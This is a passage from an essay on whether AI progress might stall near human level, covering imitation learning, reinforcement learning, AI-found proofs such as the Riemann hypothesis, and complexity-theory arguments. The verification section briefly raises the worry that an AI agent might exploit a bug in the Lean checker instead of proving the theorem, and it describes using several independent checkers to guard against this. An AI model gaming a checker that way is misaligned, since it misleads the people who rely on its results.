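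It would be an accident of timing, though. If progress slowed in 2028, AI would be far above the best humans at chess, somewhere inside the human range at long projects, and perhaps still below a cat at catching mice. The argument also depends on reinforcement learning mostly bringing out abilities a model already has, which is harder to believe now that AI has solved famous open problems. And it depends on training compute being the main source of progress, which Kaplan's figures contradict for recent years.

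A shortage of chips or power would more directly limit how many copies of a system can run and how much they cost to use. Suppose a superhuman chemist needed a thousand times as much computing power as a human brain. On Carlsmith's central estimate, Colossus 2 could still run about 1,100 of them at once. A company might charge so much for access that most laboratories kept hiring human chemists, even though the machines were better.

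Energy might set a limit between cat-level and human-level ability only for a robot that has to carry its own computer. At Colossus 2's efficiency, matching a human brain takes about 860 watts on the central estimate. A cat's cortex has about a 65th as many neurons, so by the same crude scaling, matching a cat's brain would take about 13 watts. A one-kilowatt-hour battery could run the cat-level computer for three days but the human-level one for little over an hour, not counting the energy the robot needs to move. If chips keep improving by a factor of 1.28 a year, this limit will ease, with the human-level figure falling to about 73 watts in ten years. A robot with a good radio link can also leave most of the computing to a data centre whenever it can tolerate the delay.

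## Limits set by learning from humans

Of the proposed obstacles, AI's dependence on human data is the most closely tied to humans. The argument is that a language model that learns to predict human text perfectly will write what people write, so its work will be about as good as theirs.

The details of training support this argument. For each word in the data, the training algorithm calculates the loss

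L = −ln p

where p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11. Training lowers the average loss, which is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in human text. If 30 per cent of writers answer a certain question wrongly, the best predictor gives their mistake a probability of 30 per cent. A model that was certain of the right answer would do worse.

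Lin, Hilton and Evans saw this effect in *TruthfulQA* (2021). They wrote 817 questions, such as what happens to someone who eats watermelon seeds, that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. People gave true answers 94 per cent of the time and the best model 58 per cent. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones, apparently because they had learned the misconceptions better.

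If a page begins like the work of a leading chemist, a good predictor should continue it as a leading chemist would. The imitation argument therefore implies a limit near the level of the best humans in the data, rather than the average person.

### The supply of human text

Human text may also run out. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Will we run out of data?* that the usable stock of public text is equivalent to about 300 trillion tokens, though it could be three times larger or smaller. They expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032, and thought it would support a training run of about 5 × 10²⁸ operations.

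Developers still seem to be some way from using up the available text. In November 2026, LeCun put the training data for a large language model at 20 to 30 trillion tokens, at most a tenth of the estimated stock. Kaplan put most of that year's Claude models below 10²⁶ training operations, and the available text would support 500 times that number. But good writing on advanced subjects is much scarcer than text in general, and may run short sooner.

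A shortage of human-written text would slow learning from it and stop a model at whatever level it had reached by then, which needn't be human level. Developers can also train on text that models generate. Shumailov and colleagues found in 2024 that models deteriorate if each generation learns from the unfiltered output of the last, because rare facts and phrases disappear. Filtering the output makes a large difference. If a model writes a million proofs and a program removes the invalid ones, the rest are sound training data whether or not a person could have written them.

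### Better than the people in the data

Even plain imitation can produce a model better than the people it imitates, as long as their mistakes differ. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Transcendence* by training small language models on records of people's online chess games. The models were given only the moves, without a board or any advice about which moves were good. One version learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from those rated up to 1300, and a third from those rated up to 1500.

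The researchers then rated the models by playing them against a chess program. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. By the Elo formula, the first model's 500-point lead means it would be expected to score about 95 points in 100 games against the best players it learned from. But the model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them.

The gain comes from a setting called temperature, T, which controls how strongly the model favours its likeliest move. If the model gives move i a probability pᵢ, it plays that move with probability

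qᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

At a sampling temperature (T) of 1, a model trained on human games plays like a randomly chosen player from its data, so on average it can't beat the best of them. Lowering the temperature makes it choose the most common move more often, as if the players voted on every move. If 60 per cent of players find the best move in some position and the rest split evenly between two mistakes, the model finds the best move 98 per cent of the time at T = 0.25.

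Voting removes mistakes that differ from player to player, but it makes widely shared mistakes more frequent. If 60 per cent of players fall into the same trap, a model at low temperature falls into it almost every time. Zhang and colleagues think the model trained on their strongest group of players didn't outperform them because the players' moves were too alike. Averaging can therefore make a model somewhat better than the players it learned from, but it would not bring a model trained on beginners to Magnus Carlsen's level.

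A model can also combine knowledge that no one person holds. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, while others reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, which restricts circulation to the fingers, have unusually viscous blood. Hardly anyone had read both, so nobody had proposed fish oil as a treatment. A model that has read most of medicine and physics has far more chances to find such links. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry. The mathematician Tim Gowers observed that it had used "some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. But no human had used that mathematics to solve the problem.

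Yudkowsky pointed out in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting text can also be much harder than writing it. Someone who writes "54,173,879 is the product of 6,841 and 7,919" only has to multiply two numbers, but a model that predicts the sentence from left to right has to find the factors. Similarly, a scientist writes down the result of an experiment after seeing it, but the model has to predict it beforehand. Perfect prediction would therefore require intelligence far above the human level.

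Language models predict text better than people do. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues found in 2022 that even fairly small models were better than people at guessing the next token. Luo and colleagues (2024) gave neuroscientists and language models pairs of abstracts, one real and one with altered results, and asked which was real. Each model's answer was the abstract whose text it predicted better. The models were right 81 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the neuroscientists.

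This refutes the idea that human text contains only human-level lessons. It is less clear that better prediction leads to better work. A perfect predictor asked to write a neuroscience paper would write the kind of paper neuroscientists write, even if it could write a better one. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored lower on an index of general ability, largely because o3 was trained with more reinforcement learning.

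### Learning from outcomes

Because reinforcement learning scores a model on its results, a method that no human has used earns full credit if it works.

The clearest demonstration is AlphaGo Zero, the October 2017 version of DeepMind's Go program, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described that year in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*. It began with the rules of Go and a neural network with random parameters. For any position, the network gave a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who would win. Before each move, the program used the network to explore about 1,600 continuations, and this search usually found a better move than the one the network had rated most likely. The program played whole games against itself this way.

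After each game, training adjusted the network so that its first guesses moved closer to the moves the search had ranked highest, and its estimate closer to the actual result. The improved network made the next search stronger, which in turn gave the network a better target. Because the opponent was always a copy of the program, it was never far too strong or too weak to learn from. The final version played 29 million games against itself in 40 days.

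Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on the moves of human experts. It was better than AlphaGo Zero at predicting what professionals would play, yet AlphaGo Zero could beat it after less than 24 hours of training. The comparison clearly shows that imitating experts well is different from playing well. But Go has exact rules, which let a computer play millions of games, and every game has a clear winner.

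Developers can do something similar with language models on verifiable tasks, whose results a program can check cheaply and reliably. In one common method, the model attempts the same problem several times, and each attempt scores 1 if it passes the check and 0 if it fails. The algorithm then calculates an advantage for each attempt,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

where rᵢ is the attempt's score, m is the average score of the group and s is the standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training makes the steps of the successful attempts more likely and those of the failed attempts less likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that this kind of training had raised one model's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71 per cent, without showing it any human solutions during that stage.

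The formula also shows a weakness of the method. If every attempt fails, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has only a 6 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 64. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that, given hundreds of attempts, models without reinforcement learning solved at least as many problems as models with it. They concluded that the training mostly made models more reliable at things they could already do occasionally. This reasonably described the models they tested, but it doesn't fit what AI did in 2026.

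### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann connected the irregular spacing of the prime numbers to what is now called the Riemann zeta function, as Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, explains. The function starts from the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

which mathematicians extend to complex numbers s for which the sum itself has no finite value. The function equals zero at −2, −4 and every further negative even number. Riemann's hypothesis was that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly ½. If so, a standard formula for the number of primes up to x is never wrong by more than about √x ln x / 8π, once x is above a few thousand. There are about 37.6 billion primes up to a trillion, for example, and the formula's error there can't exceed about 1.1 million.

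On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check that each step follows from earlier ones. Williams (2026) says in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that this is probably more Lean than people have ever written.

A computer check could mislead if the program proved the wrong statement or the checker had a bug. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers ruled out both within a day. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted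 the proof. Some people had begun to worry that an AI agent might exploit a bug in Lean instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, says that using several checkers protects against a bug in any one of them. He wrote one of the two checkers that have themselves been formally proved unable to accept a false result.

The check was also quick for a proof of this size. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files passed and that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes.

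Alpöge did a substantial part of the work. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a note in which he says he saw how to combine two very different ideas in a simplified setting, then found the corresponding setting for the real problem. From there, he says, Claude "far outpaced" him. An older proof of a related theorem had used repeated zeros, but whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of these. The ideas from the simplified setting led Alpöge and Claude to try a chain of transformations instead, and the length Claude suggested for the chain astonished him. Quanta Magazine judged that, unlike other recent AI results, this one seems to have needed its human guide's expertise.

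Because a team produced the proof, it doesn't show that Claude could have found the argument alone. It is still hard to reconcile with a limit at the level of the best humans in the training data. Mathematicians had failed to find a proof for more than 160 years, and the best human on the team says that the machine surpassed him.

One doubt about AI's earlier results was that the famous problems it solved might have happened to be easy for machines. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that when OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems in October, its AI had solved fewer than a tenth of the problems it was given. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, argues that the Riemann hypothesis is different because people had named it in advance as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. That answers the objection that the problem was chosen afterwards, but AI still fails on most of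 the open problems people give it.

### VP ≠ VNP

Three days later, Anthropic released a proof to which humans had contributed much less. An internal Claude model found the proof, wrote a 70-page paper and produced about 73,000 lines of Lean, while researchers helped improve the presentation, according to *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026).

The theorem concerns the determinant and the permanent, two numbers calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the first row and c and d in the second, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For an n × n table, both add up n! products, but the determinant gives half of them a minus sign. The minus signs allow a shortcut, so a computer can find the determinant of a 20 × 20 table in a few thousand steps, although the full formula has more than two quintillion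 products. Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that the permanent has no comparable shortcut.

More exactly, VP contains the families of polynomials that a modest number of additions and multiplications can compute, where "modest" means bounded by a fixed power of n. VNP is a larger-looking class that includes the permanent, and if the permanent were in VP, the two classes would be equal. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) gives Anthropic's result, which is that the permanent needs at least

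2^(c (log n)^(4/3))

operations, for some constant c. If c is 1 and the logarithm is to base 2, this is n² when n is 2⁸, n³ when n is 2²⁷ and n⁴ when n is 2⁶⁴. The exponent keeps growing, so no fixed power of n is enough. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ operations, so the true cost could be far higher.

OpenAI released its own proof, also with a Lean version, about four hours after Anthropic. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, reports that the two proofs share some ideas but differ at important steps, and that the Cambridge researcher Tom Gur thought the advance went far beyond the techniques mathematicians had. But both proofs also use an old method. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that they use an elaborate form of compression and then finish with diagonalization, which he calls "the oldest trick in the book".

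The imitation ceiling does not exist for mathematics that a computer can check. These proofs may only recombine human mathematics, as all mathematics does to some degree, but a machine that recombines human ideas into proofs no human could find has still surpassed the best humans at that task. AI had also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis a month earlier, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes, so the result was not a single lucky event.

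### Tasks without a cheap check

The argument is much stronger for work such as essays, business strategy and legal advice, where no program can tell whether the result is good. Here developers often train on human preferences. People compare two answers, A and B, and a second model learns to give each answer a score r so that the chance of a person preferring A is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

The formula that turns people's choices between answers into scores is the Elo formula for rating chess players, with a different scale. The language model then learns to write answers with high scores. If people can't see that one answer is better than another, they choose each half the time, the scores come out equal, and training doesn't favor the better answer. Worse, people have biases, and the model learns to write answers that appeal to those biases.

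Training on human preferences limits an AI to the quality people can recognise, which is usually higher than the quality they can produce. Many readers who could never write a great novel can tell that one novel is better than another. An AI trained on the preferences of the best critics might therefore write better than any living novelist, though perhaps only in ways those critics could appreciate.

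The time and money needed to check answers matter, as well as the checker's skill. Training with eight attempts at each of 10,000 problems needs 80,000 checks. A computer that takes one second to check a short proof could do that many in a day or so. A doctor who spent half an hour on each medical answer would need 40,000 hours, or about 20 working years. Many tasks have a reliable check that is too slow and expensive to repeat thousands of times, such as a clinical trial for a new drug.

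In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They report that when leading AI agents were asked to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents wrote. Yudkowsky expects far more dramatic consequences from AI than they do, but he divides tasks in nearly the same way. He thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test".

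Software lets us measure the gap directly, because automatic tests and human reviewers can judge the same code. In 2025 METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from open-source projects. Its code passed the automatic tests 38 per cent of the time. But when people reviewed the passing code, none of it was good enough to add to the project as it stood, because of problems such as missing documentation and poor test coverage. Newer models are much better, but the reviewers in this study judged qualities that the automatic tests did not measure.

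When Alpöge tried to produce a version of the Riemann proof that people could read, it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true", as quoted in McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*. Lean can check whether a proof is valid, but not whether it explains anything. AI's proofs are not always this unwieldy. Claude's paper on VP ≠ VNP is only 70 pages long.

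It is harder to say whether the gap is growing. The best score on the Remote Labor Index, where people judge the work against a professional's, rose about sixteenfold in the thirteen months to November 2026. Over roughly the same period, AI went from competition mathematics to the Riemann hypothesis. We have no common unit for comparing these gains. The evidence supports a gap, but it also shows rapid progress on open-ended work.

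### Whether gains carry over

If training on mathematics and programming also improved essays and legal advice, it would matter less that these are hard to check. Early evidence was mixed. When OpenAI introduced o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, people strongly preferred its answers to GPT-4o's in mathematics, programming and data analysis, but didn't prefer them in personal writing.

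*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 20 models tuned for reasoning. Most of those that improved at mathematics gained little elsewhere. But the training method made a large difference. In a controlled experiment using only mathematical problems, a model trained by reinforcement learning tended to improve on other tasks too, while one trained to copy worked solutions often got worse at them. Learning from outcomes seems to do less damage to what a model already knows, and habits such as checking its own work are useful well beyond mathematics.

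Developers can also make an open-ended task partly verifiable. For OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), 262 doctors wrote checklists for judging answers in 5,000 medical conversations. An item might give credit for telling a patient to call an ambulance. A language model applies the checklists, so each doctor's judgement can be reused thousands of times. GPT-4o scored 32 per cent and o3, a reasoning model, scored 60. Reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks may not account for all of the gain, because the two models also differ in other ways.

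A checklist still contains only what the doctors who wrote it thought to include. A model could satisfy every item and get no credit for noticing a rare disease that none of them had considered. The patient's later recovery would be better evidence than the checklist, but recovery can take months, and some patients recover after bad advice.

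## Limits set by computational difficulty

Tasks whose answers can be checked quickly are easier to train on, but they can still be hard to solve. Suppose a caterer must choose which of 50 dishes to serve at a wedding. Each of the 200 guests makes three requests, such as "serve the salmon, serve the cake, or leave out the nuts", and will be happy if the caterer grants at least one. Checking whether a menu would satisfy every guest means looking at no more than 600 requests. But each dish can be in or out, so there are 2⁵⁰ possible menus, or about 1.1 quadrillion. A computer that checked a billion menus a second would need 13 days to try them all. With 60 dishes it would need 36 years, and with 100 dishes about 40 trillion years.

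Computer scientists call this problem 3-SAT. The dishes are variables, each either true or false, and each guest's three requests form a clause. Trying every combination takes exponential time, because each extra variable doubles the work. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps on an input of size n never exceeds a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. In the caterer's case, the proof is a menu that pleases everyone. 3-SAT is NP-complete, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would provide one for every problem in NP. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that tens of thousands of problems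 are equivalent in this way. They include the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour of a list of cities. Nobody has proved that P and NP are different, but most computer scientists believe they are.

### Why hard problems might hold AI back

Extra speed helps little when the amount of computation grows exponentially with the size of the problem. A computer a thousand times faster than the caterer's could handle only about ten more dishes in the same time. The writer Ramez Naam and the technologist Nathan Myhrvold have used facts like this to argue that AI will not become overwhelmingly more capable than people.

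The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen lays out the argument in *Complexity no Bar to AI* in order to refute it. The argument is that most problems an intelligent agent faces are NP-complete or harder. No agent can solve large problems of this kind, so the best agent will solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals. Its rewards will also be only slightly larger, which will matter little in the long run. AI will therefore make little difference, however intelligent it becomes.

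Naam applied this reasoning to the design of AI. He argued that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows as the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. The figure presumably comes from the square root of 2, which is about 70 per cent of 2. But, as Gwern replies, the AI could copy itself, producing an equally intelligent successor with almost no effort.

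### Worst cases and good enough answers

When computer scientists call a problem hard, they usually mean that no algorithm solves every case quickly. Most of the cases people care about may still be easy. Modern programs for 3-SAT and similar problems set one variable at a time and work out what follows. When they reach a contradiction, they identify which earlier choices caused it and add a clause that forbids that combination. Forbidding one combination of three true-or-false values eliminates an eighth of all possible assignments. Gwern quotes a planning researcher whose program solved a problem with almost 20 million variables in 14.5 seconds. That case was extreme, but problems with hundreds of thousands of variables are routine.

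A nearly perfect answer is also often good enough for practical uses such as planning shipping routes. By 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 of the world's cities that was at most 0.0474 per cent longer than the shortest possible.

Guaranteed results are much weaker. If a direct route is never longer than a detour, a method from 1976 always finds a tour at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest one. In 2020 three researchers lowered that factor to 1.5 minus 10⁻³⁶, according to Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026).

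Some problems are hard even to approximate. Suppose a city wants to put cameras at as few junctions as possible, with a camera on at least one end of every street. A simple method picks any street without a camera, puts cameras at both ends, and repeats until it has covered every street. This method never uses more than twice the minimum number of cameras. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI proved the unique games conjecture, as Computational Complexity reported. Earlier work had shown that if the conjecture is true, then unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee to do appreciably better than twice the minimum in every city. Even so, a good program might find the best arrangement for any real city.

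An agent can also change the problem. In one of Gwern's examples, warehouse robots that navigate less well than people can follow markers on the floor.

Complexity theory still has practical implications for the limits of AI, though some people conclude from the points above that it has none, as in *10 quick takes about AGI*. People design codes so that typical cases are hard as well as the worst ones. Colossus 2 is a data centre with the computing power of about 1.1 million H100 chips. If it could test one key with each arithmetic operation, it would take about ten billion years to try every key of 128 bits, a common length for encryption. A superintelligence without a shortcut would have to steal the key. But this limit is far above human level, since a person testing keys by hand wouldn't get through the first million.

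### Chess on a larger board

Chess is a good test of the argument because computer scientists have proved that a general version of it is hard. In *Computing a Perfect Strategy for n × n Chess Requires Time Exponential in n* (1981), Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that any algorithm that can always tell who wins from a given position on an n × n board needs time exponential in n. Their version of chess has more pieces on larger boards and omits the rule that allows a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. The result doesn't depend on whether P equals NP.

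Yet chess programs are far stronger than Magnus Carlsen. This is possible partly because the theorem describes how the work grows as the board gets larger, while people play on 64 squares. For any single board size, a large enough table could list the best move in every position. Ordinary chess has roughly 5 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions, too many for anyone to build that table, so today's programs don't play perfectly. But Carlsen doesn't either, and a program can beat him by making fewer mistakes. Myhrvold had mentioned chess and Go as successes for AI while arguing that hard problems would always leave work for people. Gwern points out that both games are hard in the way that was supposed to limit machines.

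Complexity theory also doesn't account for hardware speed or program quality. Two players can face the same exponential growth while one thinks a million times faster. Humans face the same limits as machines, and usually reach them on much smaller problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, observes that robots wouldn't need to solve every NP problem quickly to defeat humanity. They would only need "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics" that evolution gave us.

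### What a small advantage is worth

A machine that can solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals may still gain a lot. If a shipping company has revenue of $100 million and costs of $97 million, using better planning to cut costs by 1 per cent raises its profit by about a third. In a contest, the winner may take everything, and a competitor with a 55 per cent chance of winning each round has an 84 per cent chance of winning most of 101 rounds and a 99.9 per cent chance of winning most of 1,001.

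These examples depend on competition, where a small improvement can have a large effect if it is enough to beat a rival. Forecasting the weather or designing a drug doesn't require beating a rival, so a small improvement isn't magnified in this way.

Gwern also gives a more general reply, that greater intelligence can have enormous consequences despite diminishing returns. A house mouse has about 71 million neurons, a cat 760 million and a person 86 billion. The cat has about 11 times as many as the mouse, but isn't as good at catching mice as that ratio might suggest. If extra neurons bring diminishing returns, animals had been facing them for hundreds of millions of years before humans evolved. Even so, the difference between a cat and a clever human was enough to give humans control of most of the planet, and nothing in complexity theory suggests that returns diminish more sharply just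 above the human level.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

P ≠ NP would mean only that 3-SAT needs more than polynomial time. Defenders of the argument could strengthen it with the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999. Under this hypothesis, there is some constant c greater than zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest cases with n variables. Better algorithms could lower c, but each extra variable would still multiply the work by a fixed amount. The best proven method before October 2026 took about 1.307ⁿ steps, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*. For 50 variables, that is about 650,000 steps, though the formula omits slower-growing factors that can be large.

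On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written refutation of the hypothesis. Anthropic then released its own. An internal Claude model had found the core algorithm ten days earlier "with 14M output tokens and no human input", as Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) records. The notation 2^o(n) means that the exponent grows more slowly than n, so the cost of each extra variable, as a multiple of the work so far, shrinks towards nothing. Computational Complexity gives the main part of OpenAI's running time as

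2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

where the O hides a constant. Suppose this constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2. The exponent is then n when there are 2¹⁶ variables, three quarters of n when there are 2⁶⁴, and half of n when there are 2²⁵⁶. The older method's exponent is about 0.39n, so the new one would overtake it only at around 2⁵⁶⁰ variables. The observable universe has far fewer atoms than that.

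The true figures are even less practical. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider of TU Wien calculates from the settings in OpenAI's paper that its algorithm simply tries every combination on inputs with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. On any input that fits in a computer's memory, the algorithm is therefore no better than the caterer's plan of trying every menu. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of it will ever beat the programs people already use.

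The result also does not help with many other problems in NP. A programmer might turn a travelling salesman problem into 3-SAT by using one variable for each pairing of a city with a position on the tour. For 50 cities, that makes 2,500 variables before adding any to keep track of distances. An exponent slightly smaller than 2,500 does not help, because the best direct method takes only about 2⁵⁰ steps.

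P versus NP is still open. Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP and doesn't expect a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". He adds in the same December post that the practical question could have a different answer from the formal one. P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, or the two could differ while existing programs solve every case that matters. Apart from breaking codes, he is running out of real problems that would still need P = NP.

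The refutation therefore makes little practical difference to the already weak argument that hard problems will hold AI back. It does more damage to confidence in unproven claims of hardness. Fortnow conceded in Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) that nobody could be sure of the strong version of the hypothesis, but he thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove it soon. People believed such assumptions largely because able researchers had looked for faster algorithms and failed to find them. Their failure is weaker evidence about what a machine could find, especially now that a machine has found an algorithm they missed.

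However, some of the evidence from AI shows that certain problems are hard, including the proofs of the unique games conjecture and of VP ≠ VNP. Machines will face some computational limits, but these depend on the structure and size of each problem, not on human ability.

### Gödel's theorem and human insight

The philosopher John Lucas claimed to have found a limit that applies to machines but not to people. His argument, in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), relies on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. The theorem applies to any formal system F (a set of axioms and rules that a computer could apply) that covers basic arithmetic. Gödel showed how to write a sentence of arithmetic, G, that in effect means "F cannot prove this sentence". If F is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, it can't prove G, so G is true.

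The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In outline, it goes like this:

1. Suppose that a machine can prove exactly what a human mathematician can. Its results are then the theorems of some formal system F.
2. If F is consistent, the machine can't prove the sentence G for that system.
3. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
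4. The mathematician therefore knows something the machine can't prove, so no machine can match her.

The standard objection, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam raised in 1960, is to the third step. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if F is consistent, then G is true. The machine can prove that as well. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent, and F now describes everything she can prove. Nobody knows that human mathematical reasoning is consistent. Gottlob Frege spent years building arithmetic on logical axioms, until Bertrand Russell showed him in a 1902 letter that they led to a contradiction.

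Penrose replied that mathematicians correct their mistakes, and that his argument concerns only what they would accept as beyond doubt after careful reflection. But Frege reflected carefully on his axioms, and they were still inconsistent. If mistakes don't count against people who can correct them, they shouldn't count against a machine that can do the same. Gödel's theorem limits only a machine whose results are consistent.

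If Lucas and Penrose were right, machines would fall short of humans, but only in a certain kind of mathematical insight. Their argument doesn't limit how good a machine can be at chess or chemistry. The limit also would not have stopped AI from proving the Riemann hypothesis, because the proof can be written in Lean, which is a formal system. Penrose thought that the brain uses physics no computer can simulate, so even he accepted that a different kind of machine might have this insight if it used the same physics.

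### Whether learning to be human-like is intractable

More recently, Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues argued in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024) that no practical amount of computation could produce human-like cognition by learning from data. To make their case as strong as possible, they imagined an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data on human behaviour and can use any learning method she likes.

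In their formal version, a probability distribution D generates situations together with the ways a person might behave in them. Dr Ingenia can draw as many samples from D as she has time for. She has to find a program, no longer than some limit, that is slightly better than random guessing at doing what a person might do. Van Rooij and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time learning method can reliably meet even this very low standard unless randomized algorithms can solve every problem in NP efficiently, which few computer scientists believe.

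The proof shows how to turn each case of an NP-hard problem into a data distribution for which a good short program exists only if the answer is yes. A method that always found such programs would therefore also solve the NP-hard problem.

The proof works only if the method must succeed on every distribution someone might construct, as Michael Guerzhoy argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024). Human behaviour is only one distribution, and probably a very orderly one compared with a puzzle made to defeat learners. Thirsty people tend to drink, for example. To repair the proof, someone would have to define "human-like" mathematically and show that such data are hard to learn from. They would also have to account for the biases of actual learning systems, which find some patterns much more easily than others. Guerzhoy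 regards both as serious barriers, and he seems to be right. Without that repair, the theorem doesn't show that human behaviour is hard to learn, just as the result about enormous chessboards doesn't show that ordinary chess is hard.

The theorem also sets the standard so low that existing systems are evidence against applying it this way. Language models learned from data and predict what people will write far better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that text is only a small part of human behaviour, and that a model can do well in common situations while failing in the many rare ones. This may be true, but their theorem doesn't show that the rare situations are the hard kind.

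If that conclusion were sound, it would put a limit below human level on how closely a learned program could resemble a person. But a machine could be more capable than a person without resembling one, as chess programs are at chess. The argument from Gödel's theorem would also keep machines below people, but only in one narrow area of mathematics. Ordinary computational hardness would stop machines at different points on different problems, mostly well above what people can do unaided. None of these arguments explains why machines would catch up with the most capable humans and then stop.

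## Limits set by an unpredictable world

The world's unpredictability could explain better than coincidence why machines might stop near human level. If an election result depends partly on chance, nobody can forecast it perfectly, and the best human forecasters may already know nearly everything that can be known in advance. If so, a far more intelligent machine would forecast elections hardly any better than they do.

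### Irreducible error

Irreducible error is the error that remains for any predictor because the available information doesn't fully determine the outcome. It can be quantified with the Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy. If a forecaster gives an event the probability p, the score is (p − o)², where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50 per cent to every question scores 0.25.

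Suppose an event has a true chance b, given all the available information. Over many events like it, the forecaster's average score is

b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p² = b(1 − b) + (p − b)²

The last term comes from the forecaster's misjudgement and is zero when p equals b. The term b(1 − b) doesn't depend on the forecaster. For events with a 70 per cent chance, it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so nobody can average a better score than that.

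This makes clever people and far better minds hard to tell apart. On such events, a person who always says 65 per cent averages 0.2125, and a perfect forecaster averages 0.21. On any short test, luck affects the scores much more than this difference in skill does. Over 100 independent questions, the person would beat the perfect forecaster about 29 per cent of the time. The gap would take about 1,300 questions to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out luck.

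But the floor depends on what counts as available information. Suppose half of these events have a 90 per cent chance and the other half 50 per cent, and most forecasters can't tell which are which. Their best forecast is 70 per cent for every event, which gives an average score of 0.21. A forecaster who can tell them apart can average 0.17. The clue might be in a document nobody has read, or it might take a new inference from documents that everyone has read. So what looks like the best possible score may only be the best for people who reason as we do.

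### AI as normal technology

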